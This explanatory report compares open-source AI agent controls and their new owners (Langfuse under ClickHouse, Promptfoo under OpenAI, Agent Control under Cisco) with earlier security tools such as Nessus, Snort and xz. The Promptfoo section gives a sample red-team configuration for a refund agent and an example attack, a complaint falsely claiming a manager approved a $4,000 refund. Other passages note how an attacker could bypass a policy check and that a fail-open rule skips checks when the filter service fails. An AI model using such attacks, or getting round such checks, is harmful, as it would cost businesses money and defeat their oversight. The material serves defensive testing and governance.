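### What the sum leaves out

Thousands of organisations host Langfuse themselves. Many are probably too small to save money this way, and are more likely to do it to control their data. A trace can contain everything a customer wrote to the agent, including an address or a medical reason for returning a mattress. Self-hosting keeps this on the retailer's own systems. A self-hosted copy may still send usage statistics to Langfuse. Free users can turn this off, but customers with an ordinary Enterprise key can't. Copies under Langfuse's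 separate government licence send no statistics.

Langfuse's online service, Langfuse Cloud, doesn't automatically create an independent record either, because customers can delete their own traces. A regulator would still need to ask who had permission to delete traces and whether the customer's plan included a log of deletions.

Self-hosters also get security updates later. Langfuse keeps its Cloud on the newest version, but self-hosters have to install the several releases it publishes each week themselves. LiteLLM, another program that many organisations host, announced security updates on 21 and 29 April 2026. A retailer that updated on the first of each month would have installed the earlier one ten days after the announcement. But self-hosters can also delay changes that would break their systems. Langfuse Cloud removed its old interfaces on 16 November 2026, while self-hosters can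 stay on version 3, which gets security patches until the end of January 2027.

Upgrading to version 4 could leave some agents unmonitored. Once the migration is complete, Langfuse rejects data from its oldest libraries, so a forgotten refund agent that still uses one could keep paying customers after its records stop arriving. The retailer should compare its list of agents with the incoming traces after the upgrade.

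Hosting also takes skill, because someone has to read and understand the documentation on security risks. By default, anyone who can reach a self-hosted Langfuse website can create an account with an email address and password. Another setting runs custom evaluation code inside Langfuse's worker program, where the code could reach the databases and stored passwords. Langfuse documents both risks and leaves custom evaluation code off until an administrator chooses how to run it.

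Zuplo's *The Hidden Cost of Self-Hosted Agent Control Planes* argues for leaving this work to a vendor. It criticises a competing open-source product from WSO2, which needs servers, upgrades, backups and security work before it can govern any agents. Zuplo sells a managed gateway, so it profits if readers agree, and it doesn't estimate the cost of the work it lists. The calculation for the retailer still supports Zuplo's main point for small and medium-sized users. Zuplo accepts that self-hosting can be right for organisations with isolated networks, strict rules about where data must stay, or a team that already runs similar systems.

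### ClickHouse's promises

ClickHouse bought Langfuse on 16 January 2026. In the announcement, ClickHouse promised that Langfuse would remain "100% open-source" under its MIT licence "for core features", that organisations could still self-host it at full scale, and that Langfuse Cloud would continue as a separate service. Langfuse (2026) added that it planned no changes to licensing and that the whole team would stay. However, ClickHouse can decide which new features count as core, and the licensing plans can change.

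ClickHouse also has a commercial reason to keep the free edition attractive. Every self-hosted copy of Langfuse needs a ClickHouse database, and Langfuse says it introduced thousands of teams to ClickHouse when it adopted the database. Some of those teams may later pay ClickHouse to run it. Microsoft and NVIDIA use the same strategy, but ClickHouse combines it with selling licences.

The main promises have held so far. In December 2026 the code outside the "ee" folders was still under the MIT licence, and Langfuse Cloud was still a separate service, though customers have been able to log in with a ClickHouse account since May. Langfuse released version 4 to Cloud customers and self-hosters on the same day, 17 August (Langfuse, 2026). In November the company launched a test version of its own open-source gateway for model traffic, which organisations can host themselves. The gateway can restrict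 which models each key may call but can't yet check the content of requests.

The list of paid functions has grown, however. Langfuse's *Enterprise License Key* named six in 2025, and the list had about twelve in December 2026. Some of the additions may date from before the purchase. At least two, the log of who read which records and a safer way to connect to Amazon's storage, were new functions, not free ones that Langfuse began charging for. Over the same months, self-hosters received full-text search, custom evaluation code and alerts without needing a key. So far, Langfuse still gives away the tools developers use to improve agents and charges for much of what compliance departments use to supervise people.

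## Promptfoo and Agent Control: open tools under new owners

ClickHouse sells databases, so it gains little if Langfuse's records make one company's AI model look better than another's. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a harder problem because Promptfoo, an open-source program that attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses, also tests applications built on models from OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026. Two days later, the start-up Galileo released Agent Control, an open-source policy server for agents, and within a month the networking company Cisco announced plans to buy Galileo.

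### How Promptfoo tests an agent

Developers normally run Promptfoo before releasing an agent to customers. A configuration file lists the model or application to test, the messages to send, and the conditions a good answer has to meet. A condition can simply require the answer to contain a certain word, or it can have another AI model grade the answer. Promptfoo then shows the results side by side, so the developer can compare models such as Claude and GPT on the same questions.

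Promptfoo also does red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. The retailer could describe its refund agent in a file like this, which follows the format that Cankurt, in *Promptfoo*, shows for a travel agent:

```yaml
targets:
  - id: https
    label: refund-agent
    config:
      url: https://shop.example/complaints
      method: POST
      body:
        message: '{{prompt}}'

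purpose: 'Handles complaints. May refund up to $500 without approval.'
```

Promptfoo uses the stated purpose to write attacks for this particular agent, which might include a complaint claiming that a manager has already approved $4,000. The program sends the complaint, and a grader model judges whether the reply broke the rules. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo analyses each successful attack and refines it to look for deeper faults. Cankurt counts more than 50 types of weakness that Promptfoo can test for. The retailer should run these tests against a copy of the agent that can't move real money.

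Ian Webster wrote the first version of Promptfoo in his spare time while leading AI engineering at the chat service Discord. He and Michael D'Angelo founded a company around it in 2024 and raised about $23 million. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, they reported that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, 130,000 used it each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on it. Most of those companies probably used the free version, since only about 30 of the Fortune 500 were running the paid one in July 2025.

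### OpenAI's promises and the public record

OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running agents inside companies, and promised to keep developing the open-source project. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also pledged on X to keep the current licence. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting models from many companies. These statements do not give users a legal right to the next version.

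So far, the record matches the promises. In April, Promptfoo's README described the project as part of OpenAI and still under the MIT licence, and Cankurt listed the same licence in November. Promptfoo kept releasing new versions, including one on 28 May, and some added models from OpenAI's competitors. By 21 November, Promptfoo's *Anthropic* page covered Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released that month.

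Use of Promptfoo has grown modestly. Ecosyste.ms' *promptfoo*, an entry in an index of open-source software, showed 353,228 monthly downloads from the main JavaScript archive in November 2025. By June 2026 the figure was 415,776, about 18% higher, though both counts include automated downloads.

Outside contributions are harder to measure. The Next Web counted 248 contributors at the time of the sale and Cankurt counted 394 in November, but they may have used different methods. By June, Ecosyste.ms had recorded 8,907 changes to the code over the project's history, 62% of them from two accounts that apparently belong to the founders. Attributing those changes to a single company gives Promptfoo a risk score of at least 0.62 on Boysel's measure of dependence. Promptfoo already depended heavily on its founders when OpenAI hired them, so the sale moved most of the project's expertise to OpenAI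 at once.

In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. Evals kept tests and results in OpenAI's online dashboard, whereas Promptfoo keeps tests in a file that customers can store with their own code. Customers can run these tests against any company's model, so those who switch depend less on OpenAI's platform.

OpenAI also sells a managed service for large companies, OpenAI Red Teaming. Its *Red teaming* guide forbids customers to use the service to look for vulnerabilities in anybody else's code, even open-source code, without OpenAI's written permission. The free tool's MIT licence has no such restriction, so an outside assessor can test a vendor's agent with the tool without asking OpenAI, but may still need the vendor's consent.

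### Agent Control and Cisco

Agent Control makes decisions while an agent is working. Sheth explains in *Announcing Agent Control* that a developer adds one line, `@control()`, above any function the agent can call, such as the retailer's refund function. Each time the agent calls the function, that line sends the arguments to a server, which compares them with the rules and returns deny, steer, warn, log or allow. If the server returns deny, the function doesn't run. A compliance team can change a rule on the server for every agent at once, without anyone editing the agents' code.

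None of the five answers holds a payment until a supervisor approves it, so the retailer would still need its gateway for the $4,000 refund. Agentgateway and the retailer's refund gateway both receive the name of the tool an agent chose and the arguments it passed. Sheth's claim that gateways can't detect these details is true of gateways that carry only traffic to models. Agent Control's advantage is that it can also check functions inside the agent's program that never send anything through a gateway.

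As with Microsoft's sidecar, an attacker who takes over the agent's program could skip the step that consults the policy engine. The retailer can host its own server with one command, but the default setup has no access keys, which Agent Control's README calls "dangerous for any real world usage". On a laptop, the median check took 36 milliseconds with one rule and 63 milliseconds with 50 rules.

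Sheth presented the Apache 2.0 licence as protection against dependence on one vendor, and complained that larger platforms had bought three leading open-source guardrail projects within a year. Galileo's sale came 29 days after the release. Cisco's announcement of the purchase discusses Galileo's commercial platform at length but doesn't mention Agent Control. By 30 July, Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, had completed the purchase and renamed Galileo's platform Splunk Agent Observability.

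Cisco sells filters, called AI Defense, that check agents' outputs and actions, and it had connected them to Agent Control before it bought Galileo. It therefore gains if Agent Control works better with AI Defense than with competitors' filters. It also gains if new features go into Splunk and the free server stays basic. Cisco has no obvious stake in whether the refund agent runs on Claude or GPT, because it doesn't train frontier models that compete with OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Its position would resemble OpenAI's only if customers used Agent Control to compare Cisco's filters with another company's.

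In *Securing the Agentic Future*, Sheth and Sambamoorthy give a sample rule that uses Cisco's AI Defense to block unsafe output. The rule sets `on_error` to `allow`, so output goes through unchecked if the service fails. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant, but a retailer that copied the rule for refunds would lose its check whenever the service went down.

Ashley (2026), in *Cisco To Acquire Galileo*, points out that the purchase gives one vendor data on a customer's network, security and agent behaviour. Ashley also asks whether Galileo's ability to block actions will survive inside Splunk or shrink to monitoring and alerts. In August, Galileo's *Agent Control* guide still included instructions to install the open-source packages, so Cisco had not dropped the project. But few outsiders may be ready to take over if it does. SourcePulse's *agent-control* page listed 251 stars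 (bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) in May, while Promptfoo had almost 27,000 in November.

### What an open licence secures after a sale

A sale doesn't change the licence on versions already published, but much of what makes a tool useful isn't in them.

| | Does the licence secure it? | What this means here |
|---|---|---|
| Published versions | Yes | The retailer can run, change and share its current copy for as long as it likes |
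| Use of contributors' patents | Expressly under Apache 2.0, but MIT doesn't mention patents | Users of Agent Control have the clearer protection |
| Future versions | No | OpenAI and Cisco can choose other terms for their next releases |
| The name | No | A fork would normally need a new one |
| Hosted services | No | The owner can change the price or close them |
| Maintainers' time | No | Promptfoo's founders now work for OpenAI |

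Hosted services already limit what a fork of Promptfoo could do. Promptfoo's *Inference limit* page lists groups of attacks that run only through the company's servers, including tests for bias and for medical and financial mistakes. A fork would include the public code but not the software on those servers.

A published version also becomes less useful with age. Promptfoo lists nine Claude models it once tested through Anthropic's service that are now retired there. Someone has to add their replacements and any new attacks.

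Whether an owner can change the licence depends partly on who holds the copyright. Contributors own the code they write unless they or their employers have agreed otherwise. The agreements that Riehle warns about are usually called contributor licence agreements. Other projects ask only for a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors state that they have the right to submit the code. This certificate gives the company no extra rights.

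This matters most under a copyleft licence. If Promptfoo used the GPL and had no contributor agreement, OpenAI could publish a closed version only by getting permission from everyone whose code remained in it or rewriting their parts. Ecosyste.ms lists 298 committers. Some are bots, but finding and persuading the rest would be slow and might fail.

Because the MIT licence is permissive, OpenAI could make the next version of Promptfoo closed-source without anybody's permission, whatever its contributors have signed. It would only have to keep the copyright notice. Cisco could do the same with Agent Control under slightly longer conditions. Riehle's warning is therefore weaker here, because a permissive licence already gives the vendor most of what it would need. Competitors have the same freedom, so Anthropic could build its own closed product on Promptfoo under another name.

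### When the tested company owns the test

TinyFish, a company that makes web agents, published the most detailed criticism of the Promptfoo sale. Put as a series of steps, the argument for worrying about independence is:

1. Companies use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors' models.
2. OpenAI now employs the people who decide what Promptfoo tests and how it grades the answers.
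3. Those decisions can change which model looks safer, even if every single result is accurate.
4. OpenAI may also learn from the tests where its competitors' models fail.
5. A Promptfoo result is therefore not independent evidence about an OpenAI product.

Nobody seriously disputes that companies make such comparisons or that OpenAI employs the maintainers. TinyFish adds that OpenAI has not announced any separation between the open-source project and the Frontier team.

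Whoever sets the priorities for a test set can change which model scores better without faking any results. Suppose model A fails 10% of prompt-injection tests and 2% of data-leak tests, and model B does the reverse. A set of 80 injection tests and 20 leak tests would produce an average of 8.4 failures for A and 3.6 for B. With 20 injection tests and 80 leak tests, those averages would swap.

Grading gives Promptfoo's owner, OpenAI, another kind of influence. TinyFish reports that Promptfoo's default red-team grader runs on GPT-5, so an OpenAI model grades both OpenAI's products and their competitors unless users choose a different grader. Many people never change a default setting, though this doesn't prove that the grading is biased.

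Whether OpenAI could learn about competitors' weaknesses through Promptfoo depends on where users' data goes. Promptfoo's README says that evaluations run "100% locally", but its *Data handling* page lists exceptions. To send nothing to the company's servers, a user has to supply models for every stage, including grading, turn off usage reports, and avoid both online sharing and the attacks that run only on those servers. A retailer that red-teams a Claude-based refund agent without taking these steps may reveal to an OpenAI business what the agent does and how it fails.

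OpenAI could find many of Claude's general weaknesses by running the free tool itself. It could also learn from the hosted features how particular customers' agents fail, which would help a sales team trying to move those customers to Frontier. There is no public evidence that OpenAI uses the data this way. Promptfoo also sells an edition that customers can run on their own servers with no outside connection.

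TinyFish compares the sale to two financial scandals. More than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was for work other than auditing, and before the 2008 crisis credit-rating agencies took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. The incentives are similar, but a retailer that tests its own agent is in a better position than Enron's shareholders were, because it runs the tests itself, can repeat them, and loses money if they miss a fault. The comparison fits much better when a company that sells agents asks its customers to trust a clean Promptfoo report.

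### Inspection, forks and built-in testing

Defenders of the sale can answer that the code is public, so Anthropic's engineers could find any test OpenAI wrote that was unfair to Claude. They would have reason to look, since Promptfoo's website lists teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. Inspection is much less effective when a test is missing. A reader of the code can't easily tell whether a type of attack was left out because OpenAI's agents are bad at resisting it or because the team was busy. The reader also can't examine attacks that OpenAI's servers generate.

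If inspection turns up something bad, the remedy is to fork Promptfoo. Its 23 employees would have cost about $3.5 million a year at $150,000 each, but many of them worked on sales and the paid product. Two engineers could perhaps keep the core program current for $300,000 a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, and the possibility restrains OpenAI even if nobody acts on it. Anthropic would have an obvious reason to pay for a fork if OpenAI dropped support for Claude, but probably not if OpenAI slowly neglected one category of tests. TinyFish is also right that copying the code is easier than persuading contributors and large companies to switch to the fork.

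The best reply is that teams test more often when testing is built in. TinyFish concedes that most teams skip red-teaming because it isn't part of their normal work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of teams use a separate tool that finds 80% of the faults in their agents. Across all teams, that catches 16% of faults. If 60% of teams use a built-in tool that finds only 60%, it catches 36%. The built-in tool would do worse overall only if it found fewer than 27% of faults. The gain from more testing could plausibly outweigh a fair amount of bias. But every team using the built-in tool would tend to miss the same faults, so an attacker who discovered one could use it against many companies.

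This reply supports using Promptfoo to find and fix problems, but it does little for a buyer who needs to know which supplier's model is safer. In *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, Sacra expects companies that use several suppliers' models to consider getting their testing from vendors with no tie to a model developer. The retailer could also keep Promptfoo, write its own refund tests, and choose a grader from a company whose model isn't in the comparison. It could then repeat the important attacks with another open-source tool, such as Garak, which Cankurt recommends for deeper security testing. If the two tools' results differ on which model is safer, the retailer should read the failed conversations before it signs a contract.

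## Nessus and Snort: what happened to earlier open security tools

OpenAI and Cisco bought their open-source tools too recently for anyone to know how they will treat them in the long run. Nessus and Snort, two older security programs, have much longer records. Both date from 1998 and used the GPL, and each became the basis of a company. Tenable closed Nessus's code in 2005. Sourcefire kept Snort's code open and made money in other ways, including by selling early access to its detection rules.

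### How Tenable closed Nessus

Nessus is a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks the machines on a network for known weaknesses, such as an outdated mail server. Its engine runs a large library of small scripts, called plugins, that test for particular weaknesses. Renaud Deraison, its main author, founded Tenable in 2002 to build a business on Nessus. In 2005, Deraison put the number of organisations using it at 75,000 (LeMay, 2005, *Nessus security tool closes its source*).

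Tenable first tightened the terms for the plugins. From February 2005, consultants had to fax Tenable a permission form before using Nessus on client work (Fyodor, 2005, *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*). On 5 October, Deraison announced that Nessus 3 would be free of charge but closed source and no longer under the GPL. Nessus 2 would stay under the GPL and receive bug fixes. Nessus 3 was on average twice as fast as Nessus 2, so anyone who insisted on open source would have to accept a slower scanner.

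Deraison gave two main reasons. The first was that other companies were "exploiting a loophole in the GPL" to sell or rent appliances, which are ready-to-use machines with Nessus installed. The second was that "virtually nobody" had contributed improvements to the scanning engine in six years.

The GPL allows anyone to sell copies as long as buyers can get the source, so selling the program wasn't really a loophole. The second complaint is more telling, since Nessus had tens of thousands of users and almost no outside help with its core. This probably also made it easier for Tenable to close the source, because it had few outside copyright holders to ask for permission.

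Tenable's Ron Gula gave another reason, which was that many government agencies and large companies would use Nessus only if it was not open source. Dyson (2005) called this "absolute nonsense" on a mailing list for security testers, saying that many such organizations already used it.

### The fork that found a sponsor

People had started two GPL forks by 18 October, less than two weeks after the announcement (Fendley, 2005, *GPL Nessus Forks*). More followed in 2006. Greenbone, the German company that now develops OpenVAS, says it is the only fork that remained active.

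OpenVAS had programmers who already knew Nessus and support from the German government. Before the change, developers at two German companies, Intevation and DN-Systems, had been working on client software for Nessus, mainly with support from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which went on to support OpenVAS. According to Greenbone's *Our History*, the founders worked with the BSI on what federal agencies needed from a scanner, then started the company in 2008. Internet News' *OpenVAS Charts Its Own Forked Course* (2008) reported that by December 2008 OpenVAS had reached version 2.0 and was no longer trying to keep up with Nessus.

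Greenbone gives away a community edition and sells a commercial scanner, so the fork also became an open-core business. Tenable grew much larger and went public in 2018. The two programs' user numbers are harder to compare because people can copy OpenVAS without telling anyone. Closing Nessus clearly didn't ruin Tenable, and OpenVAS gave people who wanted an open scanner an alternative.

### Snort and the price of fresh rules

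Snort is an intrusion detector. It reads network traffic as it passes and compares it with rules that describe known attacks. A rule for a flaw in an imaginary shopping program might look like this:

```
alert tcp any any -> any 80 (msg:"Attack on ShopCart 2.1";
    content:"/cart.php?cmd="; sid:1000001; rev:1;)
```

Snort raises an alert if the text after `content` appears in traffic to a web server. Every shop that runs ShopCart 2.1 can use the same rule, and it is most valuable in the days after attackers discover the flaw.

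Martin Roesch, who wrote Snort, founded Sourcefire in 2001. In *Rules licensing changes*, a March 2005 message, Roesch (2005) complained that companies were reselling rules written by Sourcefire's researchers without helping to pay for the research. Deraison made much the same complaint seven months later, but Roesch restricted only the rules. Sourcefire's new rules had a licence that banned commercial redistribution, and subscribers received them five days before other registered users. Rules that outsiders contributed under the GPL remained free in a separate set.

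If researchers publish *r* new rules a day and free users wait *d* days, free users are always missing the latest

*r* × *d*

rules. At four rules a day, a five-day delay leaves them 20 rules behind. From January 2007 Sourcefire made them wait 30 days, which would put them 120 rules behind. Guiterman (2006), in *Changes to the Sourcefire VRT Rules Subscription*, blamed obligations to "key partners" and announced subscriptions from $29.99 a year for personal use and $399 for businesses.

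Demarc, a company with products built on Snort, objected that security rules should always be free and that the delay would slow the community's review of them. In *Demarc Certified Open Signatures* (2005), it promised to publish its own rules at no charge. Demarc could do this because Snort's open engine would run anybody's rules.

Subscriptions probably brought in only a small part of Sourcefire's income. Sourcefire's *2010 Annual Report* gives revenue of $130.6 million, 60% of it from products such as appliances and 40% from services. If all 326,000 registered Snort users had bought the personal subscription, Sourcefire would have earned about $9.8 million, less than 8% of its revenue. Businesses paid more, but many registered users presumably stayed with the free, delayed rules. Free Snort was more valuable as advertising, since many customers started with it and later bought the commercial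 products. Even so, Sourcefire didn't make an annual profit until 2009.

### Who may own a security tool?

On 6 October 2005, the day after Deraison's announcement, the Israeli company Check Point said it would buy Sourcefire for $225 million. Some users feared that Check Point would close Snort's source code too. The US government worried about the sale because Snort guarded some classified military and intelligence computers.

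The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a government panel that reviews foreign purchases of American companies, opened a full investigation into Check Point's proposed purchase of Sourcefire in February 2006. The FBI and the Pentagon objected to any foreign company acquiring some of Sourcefire's technology, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *U.S. Objects to Snort Purchase by Israel-Based Check Point* (2006). The purchase would have given Check Point Sourcefire's patents, its source code and the expertise of its employees.

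The companies offered conditions but couldn't reach an agreement, and Check Point withdrew on 23 March. *Israeli Software Firm Abandons U.S. Deal* (Bridis, 2006) reports that the panel had completed only 25 full investigations in more than 1,600 reviews since 1988, and that companies had pulled out during about half of those investigations. The companies said that dealing with 12 agencies had become too complex, according to Dark Reading's *Check Point Made The Right Move In Dropping Sourcefire Bid*.

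The objection made sense even though anyone in Israel could already download Snort and read it. Sourcefire also had closed products, and its staff decided what went into the next version of Snort and which attacks the official rules would detect. A government that relies on such a tool has good reason to care who employs those people. The owner of an agent gateway has similar influence, because an update could change how the gateway handles approvals.

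CFIUS considers foreign ownership, so it offers no protection against an American owner with a conflict of interest. OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, for instance, raises no question of foreign ownership. Cisco (2013), also an American company, agreed to buy Sourcefire for about $2.7 billion, twelve times Check Point's offer. Sourcefire's revenue had reached $223.1 million the year before.

*Cisco Buys IPS Specialist Sourcefire for $2.7 Billion* (Conry-Murray, 2013) reports that Roesch pledged Snort would remain open and free. Cisco had a reason to keep that promise, because it planned to use Snort's engine and rules in its own firewalls. In 2021 it released Snort 3, a major rewrite, under the GPL. Cisco now also owns Agent Control, so its record with Snort is mildly encouraging for Agent Control's users, although Snort was much better established when Cisco bought it.

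### Suricata, an alternative with public money

By the time Cisco acquired Snort, the tool had an open-source rival called Suricata. The Open Information Security Foundation (OISF), a non-profit, announced its formation in October 2008 with a grant from the US Department of Homeland Security. The US Navy and several security companies also funded it. The foundation wrote Suricata as a new detector instead of forking Snort, and released version 1.0 under the GPL in July 2010.

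The foundation's president, Matt Jonkman, argued that work on the next Snort had stalled and that Suricata could inspect several packets of data at once. Roesch called Suricata "a clone of Snort that performs worse at taxpayer's expense". CIO's *Is Snort, the 12-year-old open-source intrusion detection and prevention system, dead?* reported that Jonkman claimed speeds of 8 to 10 gigabits per second for Suricata and Roesch claimed 50 for Snort, though both said speed depended heavily on the machine.

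Suricata could also read Snort's rules, which helped it spread because users could try it without rewriting them. Users no longer depended on Sourcefire's code, but they still needed someone to write rules every week. TaoSecurity's *DHS to Fund Open Source Next Generation IDS/IPS* (2008) had pointed out this gap when the grant was announced. It noted that open-source users already had detection engines, and it would have preferred the government to pay for a free alternative to Snort's rules.

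Homeland Security initially gave the foundation $1 million, while Sourcefire spent $18.8 million on research and development across all its products in 2010 alone. The foundation, which still develops Suricata, also asked companies to pay for versions adapted to their own products. An analyst quoted by CIO saw Suricata's main benefit as being an alternative "free from the commercial interests of Sourcefire", which could be worth having even if it was slower.

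### Terraform and OpenTofu

Terraform creates servers, databases and networks from text files that engineers write. It doesn't detect attacks, but its history shows what a fork can achieve when large companies back it from the start. In 2023 its owner, HashiCorp, moved new versions from the open-source Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License, which makes the source code available but restricts competing services. A group of companies and engineers forked the last open version as OpenTofu.

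OpenTofu is a Linux Foundation project with its own steering committee. In April 2025 it joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, at the entry level, Sandbox. TurboGeek's *OpenTofu vs Terraform in 2026* describes it as a mature program with more than 3,900 providers, the plug-ins that connect it to cloud services. The investment company Fidelity has described moving from Terraform to OpenTofu in stages, with 4 million cloud resources spread across the two programs. env0's *OpenTofu vs Terraform* names Boeing, Capital One and AMD as users, but env0 sells services for managing both programs, and companies like it had the most to lose from the new licence.

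The licence still determines what such companies can offer. Scalr's *OpenTofu vs Terraform*, updated in November 2026, says the company's service runs Terraform only up to version 1.5.7, the last open release, and uses OpenTofu for anything newer. OpenTofu has features that Terraform lacks, such as built-in encryption of the file that records what it has created. Terraform has commercial support from IBM, which has owned HashiCorp since February 2025.

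In October 2026 IBM released Terraform policy, which checks infrastructure against written rules, and promoted it as a way to govern AI agents (Chen, 2026, *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era*). A company could use it to stop an agent from creating a database that anyone on the internet can read, but rules written for it may be hard to move to OpenTofu.

### Semgrep and Opengrep

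Semgrep searches a program's source code for patterns that often lead to security faults. In December 2024 the company behind it, also called Semgrep, repeated much of what Sourcefire had done in 2005. The engine kept its copyleft licence, but other vendors could no longer use the company's rules in competing products or online services. Semgrep (2024) gave them until the end of January to stop. The company also moved experimental features and some details in Semgrep's reports to its commercial engine. Companies that used the rules internally could continue to do so.

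More than ten security companies, most of them competitors, forked the engine in January 2025 as Opengrep. They admitted their self-interest openly. "We all benefit from a standardized, open source SAST engine," wrote Varun Badhwar, the chief executive of one of them, in a post quoted by CyberScoop's *Open-source security spat leads companies to join forces for new tool*. (SAST is the industry's name for this kind of scanning.)

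In *One year of Opengrep*, Mostrous reported 43 releases, 1.74 million downloads and ten security companies using Opengrep in their products. Opengrep had made free one kind of analysis that Semgrep reserved for paying customers, and had added Windows support. Semgrep later added Windows support too, so some people may have gained from the fork without switching to it. Codacy announced in *Cloud February 2026* (2026) that its code-checking service had moved to Opengrep because of the licence change.

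Opengrep is less independent than its founders promised. At its launch, they described a 12-month plan to put it under a foundation, according to DEVOPSdigest's *Opengrep Open Source Project Launched* (2025). Mostrous's review a year later named no foundation and said that three maintainers, including Mostrous, direct the project. Outsiders submitted only 29 of its 318 code changes (9%). The maintainers also forgot to register Opengrep's name on Python's main software archive, which let a malicious user hijack the package.

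### What keeps a fork alive

Copying the code is free, but maintaining it costs *C* a year. If *k* companies share that cost equally, a fork is worth paying for when

*C* / *k* < *v*

where *v* is what each company would otherwise spend on a licence, a replacement or rewriting its product. Three maintainers at $150,000 each would cost $450,000 a year, or $45,000 for each of ten companies. A company that sells a code scanner would gladly pay that to keep its engine. The retailer, which uses a gateway but doesn't sell one, would hardly pay $450,000 to fork it alone.

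A company can also stop paying and keep using the fork, which is what Deraison and Roesch complained about. If five of the ten did so, the other five would each have to pay $90,000. Ten companies can see which of them have stopped contributing and press them to resume, but 75,000 scattered users can't. This helps explain why the surviving alternatives relied on a government or a small group of companies instead of their users' goodwill. Fyodor, who kept Nmap under the GPL, responded to the closing of Nessus by calling open source "a two-way street" and asking users to contribute code and bug reports.

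Compatibility with the original matters nearly as much as money. Suricata could read Snort's rules, OpenTofu can work with the records of Terraform's last open versions, and Opengrep runs Semgrep's rules, so users could leave the vendor without losing their own work. The retailer could likewise run its existing rules unchanged on a fork of its gateway. This advantage shrinks as the two programs develop separately. In 2005, Tenable was already preparing plugins that would work only on Nessus 3.

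### Where agent controls differ

Sourcefire could sell rules because one team's work was useful to thousands of customers. Only some parts of an agent control are like this:

| Part of the control | Useful to many organisations? | Who has to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns that reveal prompt injection | Yes | A vendor or shared project |
| List of malicious MCP servers | Yes | A vendor or shared project |
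| Attacks for testing agents | Mostly | A vendor, with additions from each user |
| The $500 refund limit | No | The retailer |
| Names of people who may approve more | No | The retailer |

For the first three, Snort's history is a good guide. A vendor could publish its gateway's code and sell the latest patterns for detecting injections, or give them to free users a month late. The delay would be dangerous because an attacker could also subscribe and learn which attacks free users couldn't yet detect. Promptfoo already keeps some of its attacks out of its public code.

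A vendor can provide a template for refund rules, but the retailer has to decide whether $500 is the right limit and who may approve a $4,000 refund. No vendor can sell the retailer weekly updates to that limit, so vendors of agent controls have less data to sell than Sourcefire had and need to charge for something else, as Langfuse does with access controls.

The refund limit also goes out of date much more slowly than a detection rule. A scanner last updated in 2005 would miss two decades of vulnerabilities, but the retailer's limit stays correct until the retailer decides to change it. A fork of a simple gateway would need fewer updates of this kind than OpenVAS does, though its maintainers would still have to fix security flaws and follow changes to MCP.

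Tenable's reason for closing Nessus also applies more to some companies than to others. Tenable had built its business on Nessus, so every appliance a competitor sold with Nessus inside could take a customer from Tenable. Microsoft and NVIDIA make their money from other products, so they have less reason than Tenable to close the code, but they could lose interest if the controls stopped helping to sell cloud services or chips. A start-up whose only product is an open-source gateway is in nearly the same position as Tenable in 2005, so the retailer should ask such a company how it expects to make money before writing 60 rules for its gateway.

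## The LiteLLM compromise, with OpenSSL and xz before it

Nessus had tens of thousands of users, but almost none helped with its engine. Any open-source checkpoint could have the same problem, because public code is safer only if competent people read it. OpenSSL and xz, two free components found on a huge number of computers, both shipped with dangerous faults that their users missed. In 2026, attackers twice slipped malicious code into releases of LiteLLM, a gateway that many organisations host to control their agents' traffic.

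### Who reads public code?

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the optimistic view in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If *n* people read a piece of code, and each has a probability *p* of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, fifty readers will almost certainly find the flaw (99.5%), but five readers have only a 41% chance. The chance depends on how many people read that part of the code closely, which may be very few even if millions use the program. The formula also assumes that readers make independent mistakes, but in practice they tend to overlook the same subtle things, so the real chance is lower.

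OpenSSL encrypts connections between browsers and websites. A feature released in March 2012 contained a mistake that let anyone who connected to an affected server read pieces of its memory, including passwords and the server's private keys. One OpenSSL developer had reviewed the feature before accepting it. The mistake stayed in public code for just over two years, until Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently. OpenSSL announced the flaw, now known as Heartbleed, on 7 April 2014. Netcraft, which surveys websites, estimated that it affected about half a million sites, or 17% of all sites with trusted security certificates.

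OpenSSL had very little money for finding such mistakes. Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, said it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. It earned more from consulting, but that work served particular customers. Within weeks of the announcement, 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million, to a new Linux Foundation fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an outside audit.

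Heartbleed is strong evidence that popular open code doesn't automatically get enough readers. It is weaker evidence against openness itself, because outsiders found the flaw, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted in a closed product. Those outsiders were security professionals whose employers paid them to look.

### The xz backdoor

xz is a set of free tools for compressing files, and nearly every Linux system includes it. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, looked after it without pay. In June 2022, after several people had complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress, Collin mentioned long-term mental health problems and reminded them that xz was an unpaid hobby project. A newcomer using the name Jia Tan had been sending useful contributions since 2021. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the right to publish releases.

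Jia Tan released a version of xz containing a backdoor on 24 February 2024. On some Linux systems, it would have let whoever held a secret key take control of the machine over the internet. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the Postgres database, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He investigated and published the finding on 29 March, 34 days after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used editions of Linux, but not the stable versions that most companies run.

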